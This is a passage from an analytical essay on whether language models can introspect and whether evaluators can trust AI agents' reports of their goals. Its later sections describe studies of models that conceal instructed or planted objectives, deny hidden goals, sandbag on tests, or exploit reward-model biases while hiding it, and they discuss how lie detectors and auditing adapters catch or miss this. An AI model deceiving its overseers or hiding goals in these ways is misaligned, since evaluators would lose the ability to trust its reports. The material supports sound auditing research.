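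The advantage also has limits. Some models change a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted whether it would do this with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Binder and colleagues didn't control for how similar the models were. If Nora had an identical twin who could predict her answers as well as she could, her own success wouldn't show that she had special access to anything. To control for similarity, Song and colleagues compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. They didn't fine-tune any of the models.

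For pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, Song and colleagues measured how much more probable a model made one sentence than the other. They also asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If models have access to their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The researchers found no such advantage once they accounted for how similar the models were. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, had the same result, even with strings of random words for which there was no correct choice.

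Controlling for similarity between models may hide some introspection. If a model's answers perfectly reflected its own probabilities, they would match another model's probabilities exactly as well as the two sets of probabilities matched each other, and similarity would account for the whole result. It is more telling that the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. But the questions were about English, not about the model, and a model could answer them from what it has learned about grammar without consulting its probabilities for those sentences. So the study is good evidence that linguists shouldn't treat a model's answers as a measure of those probabilities, but weaker evidence about what a model could report if asked about the probabilities themselves. The paper also acknowledges that larger commercial models might do better.

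Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, went back to comparing different models, also without fine-tuning. Their test, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. A model has to

- predict a particular word of its own response
- predict what it will choose in a moral dilemma after reasoning about it
- work out which of several wordings of a question led to a response it gave
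- give clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of the same model then has to guess.

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but the tasks don't all test the same thing. The first task is close to Binder's. In the third, the model can use its own response as evidence, so success is consistent with inference. Success on the fourth requires only that two copies of a model share the same associations, and the task hardly separates the models, since nearly all of them scored above 90%. The study also didn't control for similarity as Song and colleagues did.

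Naphade and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 moral dilemmas and compared its choices after reasoning with two kinds of quick answer. When they asked the model to predict what it would choose after reasoning, its answers were closer to those choices than when they simply asked it to choose. They looked for the cause in a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, where asking for a prediction made one layer draw on the text more evenly. This accounted for about 24% of the change in the answer. They conjecture that the model was analysing the dilemma more broadly. If so, it predicted its choice by thinking more about the dilemma, which is again closer to Evans's account than to Armstrong's.

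### Adding a concept to the activations

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026) differs from the tests described so far because it changes the model's internal states. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls his method concept injection. To find the pattern for "dust", he recorded Claude's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to Claude's activations while Claude processed a different prompt, which explained that a researcher could inject thoughts and asked whether Claude detected one and what it was about.

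An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning the concept. This last condition rules out the method that people attribute to Ryle, in which someone who notices that she keeps talking about dust infers that dust is on her mind.

Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4, also from 2025, did similarly well, and older Claude models generally did worse. None of the publicly released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, but some unreleased versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests gave many false alarms.

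In this set-up, a positive report from Opus 4.1 is strong evidence of an injection, while a denial is very weak evidence against one. If half the trials contained an injection and every failure was a denial, about 44% of the denials would be false. Some denials even revealed the injected concept. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

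Lindsey checked some less interesting explanations. The injections might have made Claude more inclined to say yes, but they didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Claude might also have claimed to detect something only because that let it mention the concept. So he changed the prompt to let Claude talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Its success depends on being told what to expect. When he asked just whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection.

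Another of his experiments resembles the choice blindness studies, in which people defended choices they hadn't made. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if Claude had said it, and then asked Claude whether it had meant to. Claude usually said that the word was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations before that point, Claude tended to accept the word as its own and explain why it had said it. Someone reading the text couldn't have distinguished the two cases, because the text was the same in both. This seems to fit detection, because the answer depends on an earlier internal state, though Claude's explanation is presumably invented.

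### What the model picks up

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald 2026) repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection on between 4% and 54% of the trials with a usable answer, but it identified the concept on at most 14%. Llama reported an injection on at most 32% and identified the concept on at most 13%.

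The models' wrong guesses weren't close in meaning to the injected concepts. About three quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models were faintly detecting the concept, we would expect "ocean" to produce guesses like "river". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that a model sometimes names the right concept because the injection also makes it more likely to talk about that concept.

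Their second experiment supports this. The prompt normally has the model acknowledge the explanation of the set-up with "Ok". They replaced "Ok" with the injected concept, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct identification from 6% to 24%, but its detection rate rose by no more than about 11 points at any layer. The model seems to detect the injection internally, and then to infer, or often confabulate, what was injected from other sources, including its own earlier words. This is the reverse of what we would expect from Nichols and Stich's monitor, for which content is the easy part.

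Even the detection results need careful interpretation. With injections at many layers, the models said yes just as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. At one of the better settings, Qwen said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% that it had detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either, so some effect remains, but a small change to the question or the layer could easily produce a misleading result.

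Singh and colleagues ask whether models that report injections are responding to the injection in particular or to being in an unusual state. Lindsey's experiment could not separate the two, because every injection also put the model in an unusual state. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these as injections too. The lack of a better option does not seem to explain this, because when the models could choose between an injection, a manipulation by text and neither, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen tended to say that nothing had happened.

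Outsiders can't inject anything into Claude, so this doesn't show that Opus 4.1 would make the same mistakes. A model might also be good at detecting its own states but bad at telling where they came from, just as Nora may know that a tune is going through her head without knowing whether she heard it in a shop. Singh and colleagues accept this and claim only that success in Lindsey's experiment isn't enough to show that a model monitors its activations.

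They also require more than reliability. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations' total size passes some threshold. The rule could be very reliable, but they deny that it would monitor the model's states, because nothing in it represents those states *as* the model's. A reliabilist such as Armstrong needn't require such a representation, though a printed sentence isn't yet a belief. In the terms philosophers use for people, the evidence from injection shows only patchy reliability, and it leaves open whether the model has a monitor like the one Nichols and Stich describe.

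### Control of internal states

If models can monitor their activations, they might also be able to regulate them. Ji-An and others reported that models can regulate them, but Aoki and colleagues point out that a model could have succeeded in that experiment just by writing sentences of the right kind. Aoki and colleagues therefore had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score calculated from its activations, for instance from how positive they were in tone, and had to try to raise the score without being told what it measured.

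Four open models showed no reliable control over their activations. Some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and varied across models and data sets. In one set of results, the activations became more positive over the turns whether the researchers rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or gave random scores.

This is weak evidence against access. People know many of their states without being able to adjust them on request, and these models also had to discover by trial and error which state they were supposed to change. When Lindsey told Claude models to think about a word, such as "aquariums", while copying an unrelated sentence, the pattern for that word did become stronger in their activations. But a model that reads the word in its instructions doesn't need to consult its activations to produce that pattern, so this isn't strong evidence for access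 either.

### Training reports to follow the state itself

A model that reacts to states planted in injection experiments might still be unable to report states that arise on their own. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested reports of both kinds of state in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained small models to report simple internal quantities, such as the activation of one artificial neuron when the model reads a particular word. They then compared the reports with the neuron's natural values and with values they had substituted while the model was running.

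| Do the reports follow natural values? | Do they follow substituted values? | What this suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | The model relies on something that usually goes with the value, such as the text |
| No | Yes | The model reacts to the disturbance but can't report its ordinary states |
| Yes | Yes | The report depends on the value itself |

After ordinary training, most of the models were in the first row. Tang and colleagues call this "causal bypass", because the report bypasses the state it is supposed to describe. This is like the temperature case, except that the reports were accurate on ordinary text, so a researcher who never substituted any values would have mistaken them for detection. The reports did follow substituted values quite well in some cases, mainly for neurons in early layers at words close to the question.

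The remedy was to substitute random values *during* training and grade the model's report against the substituted value. The reports then followed the substituted values much better, and followed the natural ones at least as well as before. The advantage was larger on text unlike the training text, such as Bengali for a model trained on English, where clues in the text presumably help less. This result fits detection better than any other so far.

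Researchers can also look for the difference without substituting values. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) compared models that accurately reported preferences acquired in training with models that reported them inaccurately. The accurate models used more of the same internal components for both choosing and reporting.

The detectors that Tang and colleagues trained are narrow. They worked for words at other positions in a text but not for neurons or layers outside the training, so each new neuron needed its own training. By contrast, the monitor that Nichols and Stich describe can copy any belief, including one a person acquired that morning.

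## Whether an artificial agent's reports of its own goals can be trusted

The easiest way to find out what an artificial agent is trying to do would be to ask it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, had GPT-4.1 book flights for visitors to a conference. They also instructed it to book only American Airlines, although those flights cost far more, and to keep this confidential. When they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective, it denied having one.

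An evaluator who hears a denial like this has to ask whether the agent has a goal of the kind she asked about, whether it represents that goal correctly, and whether it reports sincerely. Theories of self-knowledge help only with the second question. Katherine can be sincere and still not know whether she wants another child. GPT-4.1 gave a false answer even though it had been given its objective in writing.

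### Goals, reflexes and lies

For an evaluator's purposes, an agent has a goal if some lasting state steers its choices towards the same result in many situations, including unfamiliar ones. This is roughly a standing desire without the feelings. GPT-4.1's preference for American Airlines may not count as a goal, since deleting a line from the instructions would probably remove it.

Researchers often test lie detectors on models they have trained to say false things. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green may not be lying, because it might have come to believe the claim or learned to produce the words as a reflex. They looked at seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. The same doubt applies to an agent that denies having a goal. It might be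 lying, mistaken about itself, repeating a trained phrase, or correct.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute planted states in their own models through training, then checked whether these affected unfamiliar tasks. Some models treated the user as a woman, or in other versions a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers asked them to translate sentences into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. On tasks like this, the newer models acted on the planted belief 78% of the time, and the older ones 60%. Other models underperformed on maths questions in English. Their written reasoning mentioned doing so on 94% of new maths questions, including one disguised as a puzzle from a hedge-fund interview. This behaviour looks more like a goal than a reflex, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect what happens inside a model.

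### What each account would require

If an agent has a goal and is willing to report it, the accounts of self-knowledge suggest different things for an evaluator to look for.

| Account | What a trustworthy report would require | What an evaluator could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | A causal path from the goal to the report | Whether the report changes when she changes the goal inside the model |
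| Reliability without reasons | A measured record of true reports | Whether many reports match goals that she knows about in some other way |
| Inference | Good evidence about itself, such as a log of its choices | Whether the report improves when the agent has more of that evidence |
| Agency | A report that governs what the agent does next | Whether the agent keeps to what it said when something else would suit it better |

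A causal path from a goal to a report isn't enough for observation, because a goal can also cause a false report. An agent that wants to keep booking American Airlines might deny having that goal so that it can continue. Observation requires a path that carries the goal's content into the report, as Nichols and Stich's monitor does by copying it.

An agent can report its goals correctly by inferring them from its own behaviour, but the report may not tell the evaluator much. If the agent reads through its bookings and concludes that it favours one airline, the evaluator could have drawn the same conclusion from the same log. The report is more useful when the agent has evidence that she lacks, or when she doesn't have time to read all the bookings.

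On an agency account, the agent's statement that it will book the cheapest flight could be trustworthy even if the agent had no settled goal beforehand, as long as making the statement led it to act accordingly. Li and colleagues' results are discouraging. When they later trained GPT-4.1 to admit its hidden objectives, the model changed what it said about its conduct but still completed those objectives about as often as before.

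### Wanting something and finding it desirable

An artificial agent might answer "What do I want?" by considering which option is desirable, as Byrne thinks people do. An AI travel agent, for example, would judge that a cheap and convenient flight is best and report that it wants to book that one. The agent could be sincere, and the method often works for people, but the report is false if something other than this judgment determines what it books.

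Developers train language models to describe good conduct and to approve of it. Other parts of training may reinforce whatever behavior scores well, and the two may not produce the same preferences. A model asked about its goals could then easily report the norms it has learned while a different goal determines what it does. People face a milder version of this problem. Melissa thinks that smoking is bad and still wants a cigarette, but she can tell that she wants one because she feels a craving. It isn't clear that a model has anything comparable.

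Byrne's rule for belief is self-verifying, but his rule for desire isn't. So even if a model reports its beliefs accurately, we shouldn't assume that it will report its goals as accurately.

### Reports of preferences that training instilled

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report what drives their choices by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 agents, such as Macbeth, who was shopping for a condo, and drew five random weights between −100 and +100 for each. The weights determined how much an agent cared about features such as floor space or ceiling height. The models trained on 50 choices per agent but never saw the weights. In new choices, the weights they used correlated with the intended ones at .84 and .87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

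The researchers then asked each model, in a separate session, how heavily it was weighing each feature. It couldn't look back at its own choices, so it couldn't use the method people attribute to Ryle. Common sense wouldn't help either, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The table shows how well the reports correlated with the weights the trained models actually used.

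| Whose reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original model, before it learned the preferences | .10 | −.01 |
| The model after it learned the preferences | .54 | .50 |
| The model after further training in self-report | .74 | .75 |

For the further training, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models correct reports for half of the agents and tested the models on the other half. The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled. The correlation between reported and actual preferences rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation the researchers know of in people is about .80.

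These results are impressive, but they don't show how the models arrive at their reports. Plunkett and colleagues allow that learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them accurately without introspection. Singh and colleagues similarly note that the models may be drawing on stored self-knowledge, not monitoring the decision as they make it. The difference matters because stored self-knowledge can go out of date. If a company retrains its travel agent, the agent might go on describing its old priorities, much as Katherine might report last week's conclusion about having another child.

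Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and tracked the reports during training. Early on, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters already correlated at .82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated with its choices at only .25. Later these figures rose to .92 and .83, though nobody had trained the model to report its preferences. So a model can learn a preference well before it can describe it. By then, the information about preferences also appeared five or six layers earlier in the network. They suggest that the model can report a preference once it is stored early enough for existing machinery to use. This supports a causal path from the preference to the report, though not necessarily one that involves a monitor. A model that reported Macbeth's preferences by considering which condo he would like might use the same stored preference.

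Their results also show why it is risky for a model to report its goals by considering what seems desirable. Before training on preferences, all but the smallest model gave reports that matched their choices better than chance, probably because common sense guided both. After the models learned random preferences, their choices followed the new weights, but only the largest model's reports began to regain their earlier accuracy. An evaluator who had tested the smaller models before this training would have been wrong to rely afterwards on their good record of true reports.

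Atkinson and colleagues' internal test measures how far a model's choices and reports depend on the same components. It can't yet be used to decide whether to believe a particular agent. Accurate reporters averaged .34 and inaccurate ones .08, but the two groups' scores overlapped. A model with a low score might even be right about itself for unrelated reasons.

The preferences in these experiments are also unlike the goals that worry evaluators. Each model had a hundred sets of preferences, one for each agent it imitated, and no reason to conceal them. Jan Betley and others gave models broader tendencies. According to Plunkett and colleagues, those models trained only on examples of, say, risky choices but could then describe themselves as risk-seeking. Lindsey thinks the models need privileged access to their own internals to do this. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious, since training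 a model to take risks might also train it to call itself a risk-taker.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, give some support to the cautious reading. They produced this kind of self-description with a very small adapter, a set of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model. Adding a single pattern to the model's activations reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect. A single change may therefore affect both a model's choices and its self-description without the model inspecting anything, much as a few drinks can make Luis bolder and readier to call himself bold. They also found that models represent such tendencies separately in different domains, so an agent that reports its attitude to risk correctly may still be wrong about its other goals.

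### Models with planted behaviours

The closest available tests of concealed goals use models in which researchers have planted something objectionable. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. The models often reported their planted behaviour when asked. The researchers then trained them not to, which made such reports much rarer but did not remove the behaviours. A developer who trained a model to give reassuring answers about itself might accidentally suppress its reports in the same way.

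Models also confessed more when researchers had planted the behaviour using 40,000 invented documents that described it, rather than conversations that demonstrated it. This was true even after training against confession. The models trained on documents may have been repeating what the documents said, as Kate repeats what her therapist told her. If so, their confessions are weak evidence that a model can discover its own goals. Nobody will have written documents about a goal that a model acquires by accident, so the models trained on conversations are probably a better guide to how a model with such a goal would answer.

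Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to train reporting as a general skill. They made hundreds of models with known behaviours and trained one adapter across many of them to make each model describe its own behaviour. When they attached the adapter to models it had not been trained on, it produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, even though those models had been trained not to confess. It worked less well on behaviours that were already in a model when the adapter's training began. In two such cases, the model described the behaviour in 8% and 10% of its answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours afterwards. This is a drawback for developers who want to know about goals that arose in a model's original training.

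Their most revealing case is a copy of a model that Samuel Marks and others had trained to have a single hidden objective. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and reward models have biases. Marks and others trained their model to exploit dozens of these biases and to hide this. The copy reported 2 of 52 such behaviours when asked 100 general questions about itself. With the adapter it reported 16, including one that nobody had directly trained, but it never reported that it was trying to get high scores.

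This failure to report the goal has several possible explanations. The adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, so its training may not have prepared it to report an aim that connects many behaviours. Or the model may represent its habits without representing what they are for, as a person might know that she always agrees with her boss and not realise that she wants a promotion. Or it may have no single aim, only habits that look as if they serve one. These explanations differ on whether the model has the goal and whether it represents it, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

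Adapters and similar methods can also produce false confessions. Shenoy and colleagues applied a version of theirs to two models that another team had trained to underperform deliberately on tests (sandbagging). These models claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, but AuditBench models that don't sandbag made the same claim in 15.8% of theirs. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a confession about maximising engagement and collecting data from a model with no planted behaviour. The confession sounded specific and sinister, but most of its details depended on what the question had asked.

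### Making agents sincere, or catching them when they aren't

Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 directly for sincerity. They taught it to give some wrong answers to school-level questions and then to admit, when asked, which answers were false. The training set contained only 770 examples, none of which mentioned hidden objectives. Yet when they gave the model a secret task and asked about it, it nearly always admitted having one, even though they had instructed it not to. It falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases.

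The benefit depended largely on the admissions matching what the model believed. Li and colleagues repeated the training with very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Most of the benefit disappeared when they trained it to "admit" errors according to the real answers, which it took to be false, and much of it came back when they used the model's own mistaken answers instead. This suggests that the training makes the model more willing to say what it believes, rather than teaching it anything about itself.

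But the secret objective was in the model's instructions, so it only had to read them. An honest agent with a goal it picked up in training might have no such instructions to read. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent could pursue a goal without being able to put it into words.

Another approach is to try to detect when the agent is lying. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that use a model's activations or the probabilities it assigns to answers. When a prompt told the models to lie, the detectors' median accuracy was between 81% and 85%, with lies and honest answers weighted equally. On models trained to lie, it fell to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is chance. A fourth detector, another language model that read the first model's written reasoning, was still 82% accurate on these models, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed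 the hidden belief. Even a perfect lie detector would not catch an agent's honest mistakes about its own goals.

### Whether the regress troubles an evaluator

Nora couldn't show that her self-ascriptions were reliable by marking them in her own diary. An outside evaluator is in a better position because she can compare an agent's reports with goals that researchers planted, or with what the agent does when it has no reason to expect a check. The evaluator needs evidence that the reports are reliable, but the agent needs neither that evidence nor reasons for what it reports. People relied on thermometers in the same way, though thermometers have no evidence of their own accuracy. So the regress against externalism gives the evaluator no reason to reject an agent's reports.

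It would still be useful if the agent could give reasons, because its user could check them. If it says that it favours one airline and cites forty bookings, she can look at the bookings. Without reasons to check, she has to rely on the agent's track record.

That record may not cover the case she cares about. She is like someone who knows that Kate is usually right about herself and wants to know whether Kate is right about her mother. An agent might report planted preferences about condos accurately but be wrong about a goal that developed during months of training. Unlike a thermometer, an agent with something to hide might also answer truthfully in tests and falsely elsewhere.

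The tests themselves also remain circular in one way. To show that a model is lying, and not sincerely mistaken, researchers have to show that it believes something other than what it says, which Cooney and colleagues observe is already a kind of lie detection. The tests can therefore include only lies that researchers can detect in at least some setting, and the lies that are hardest to detect may be missing.

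### How much a denial is worth

How much an evaluator can trust an agent's report depends heavily on the agent's record, as an invented example shows. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has a certain bad goal. Suppose also that agents without the goal falsely admit to it 2% of the time. The table shows what she should expect from 1,000 such agents if the 100 that have the goal admit it 60% of the time, or only 10%.

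| | If 60% of agents with the goal admit it | If 10% of agents with the goal admit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents with the goal that deny it | 40 | 90 |
| Agents without the goal that deny it | 882 | 882 |
| Chance that an agent has the goal, given a denial | 40 in 922, about 4% | 90 in 972, about 9% |
| Agents with the goal that admit it | 60 | 10 |
| Agents without the goal that admit it | 18 | 18 |
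| Chance that an agent has the goal, given an admission | 60 in 78, about 77% | 10 in 28, about 36% |

In the first column, a denial is useful evidence, though a 4% chance of a dangerous goal may still be too high. In the second, a denial hardly changes the probability that the agent has the goal. An admission is stronger evidence in both columns, but only because false admissions are so rare. The AuditBench models falsely claimed to be sandbagging at a rate of 15.8%. If agents without the goal admitted to it at that rate, there would be only about a 30% chance that an agent in the first column had the goal after admitting to it.

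Asking twice would help if each answer were independent of the last. In the first column, two denials would then bring the chance that the agent has the goal down to just under 2%. But an agent that has learned to deny the goal will probably deny it however often she asks. Before Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter, two of their models never described their planted behaviour, even under hostile questioning. If every agent with the goal were like that, a denial would *raise* the chance that the agent had it, from 10% to slightly over 10%, because only agents without the goal would ever admit to it.
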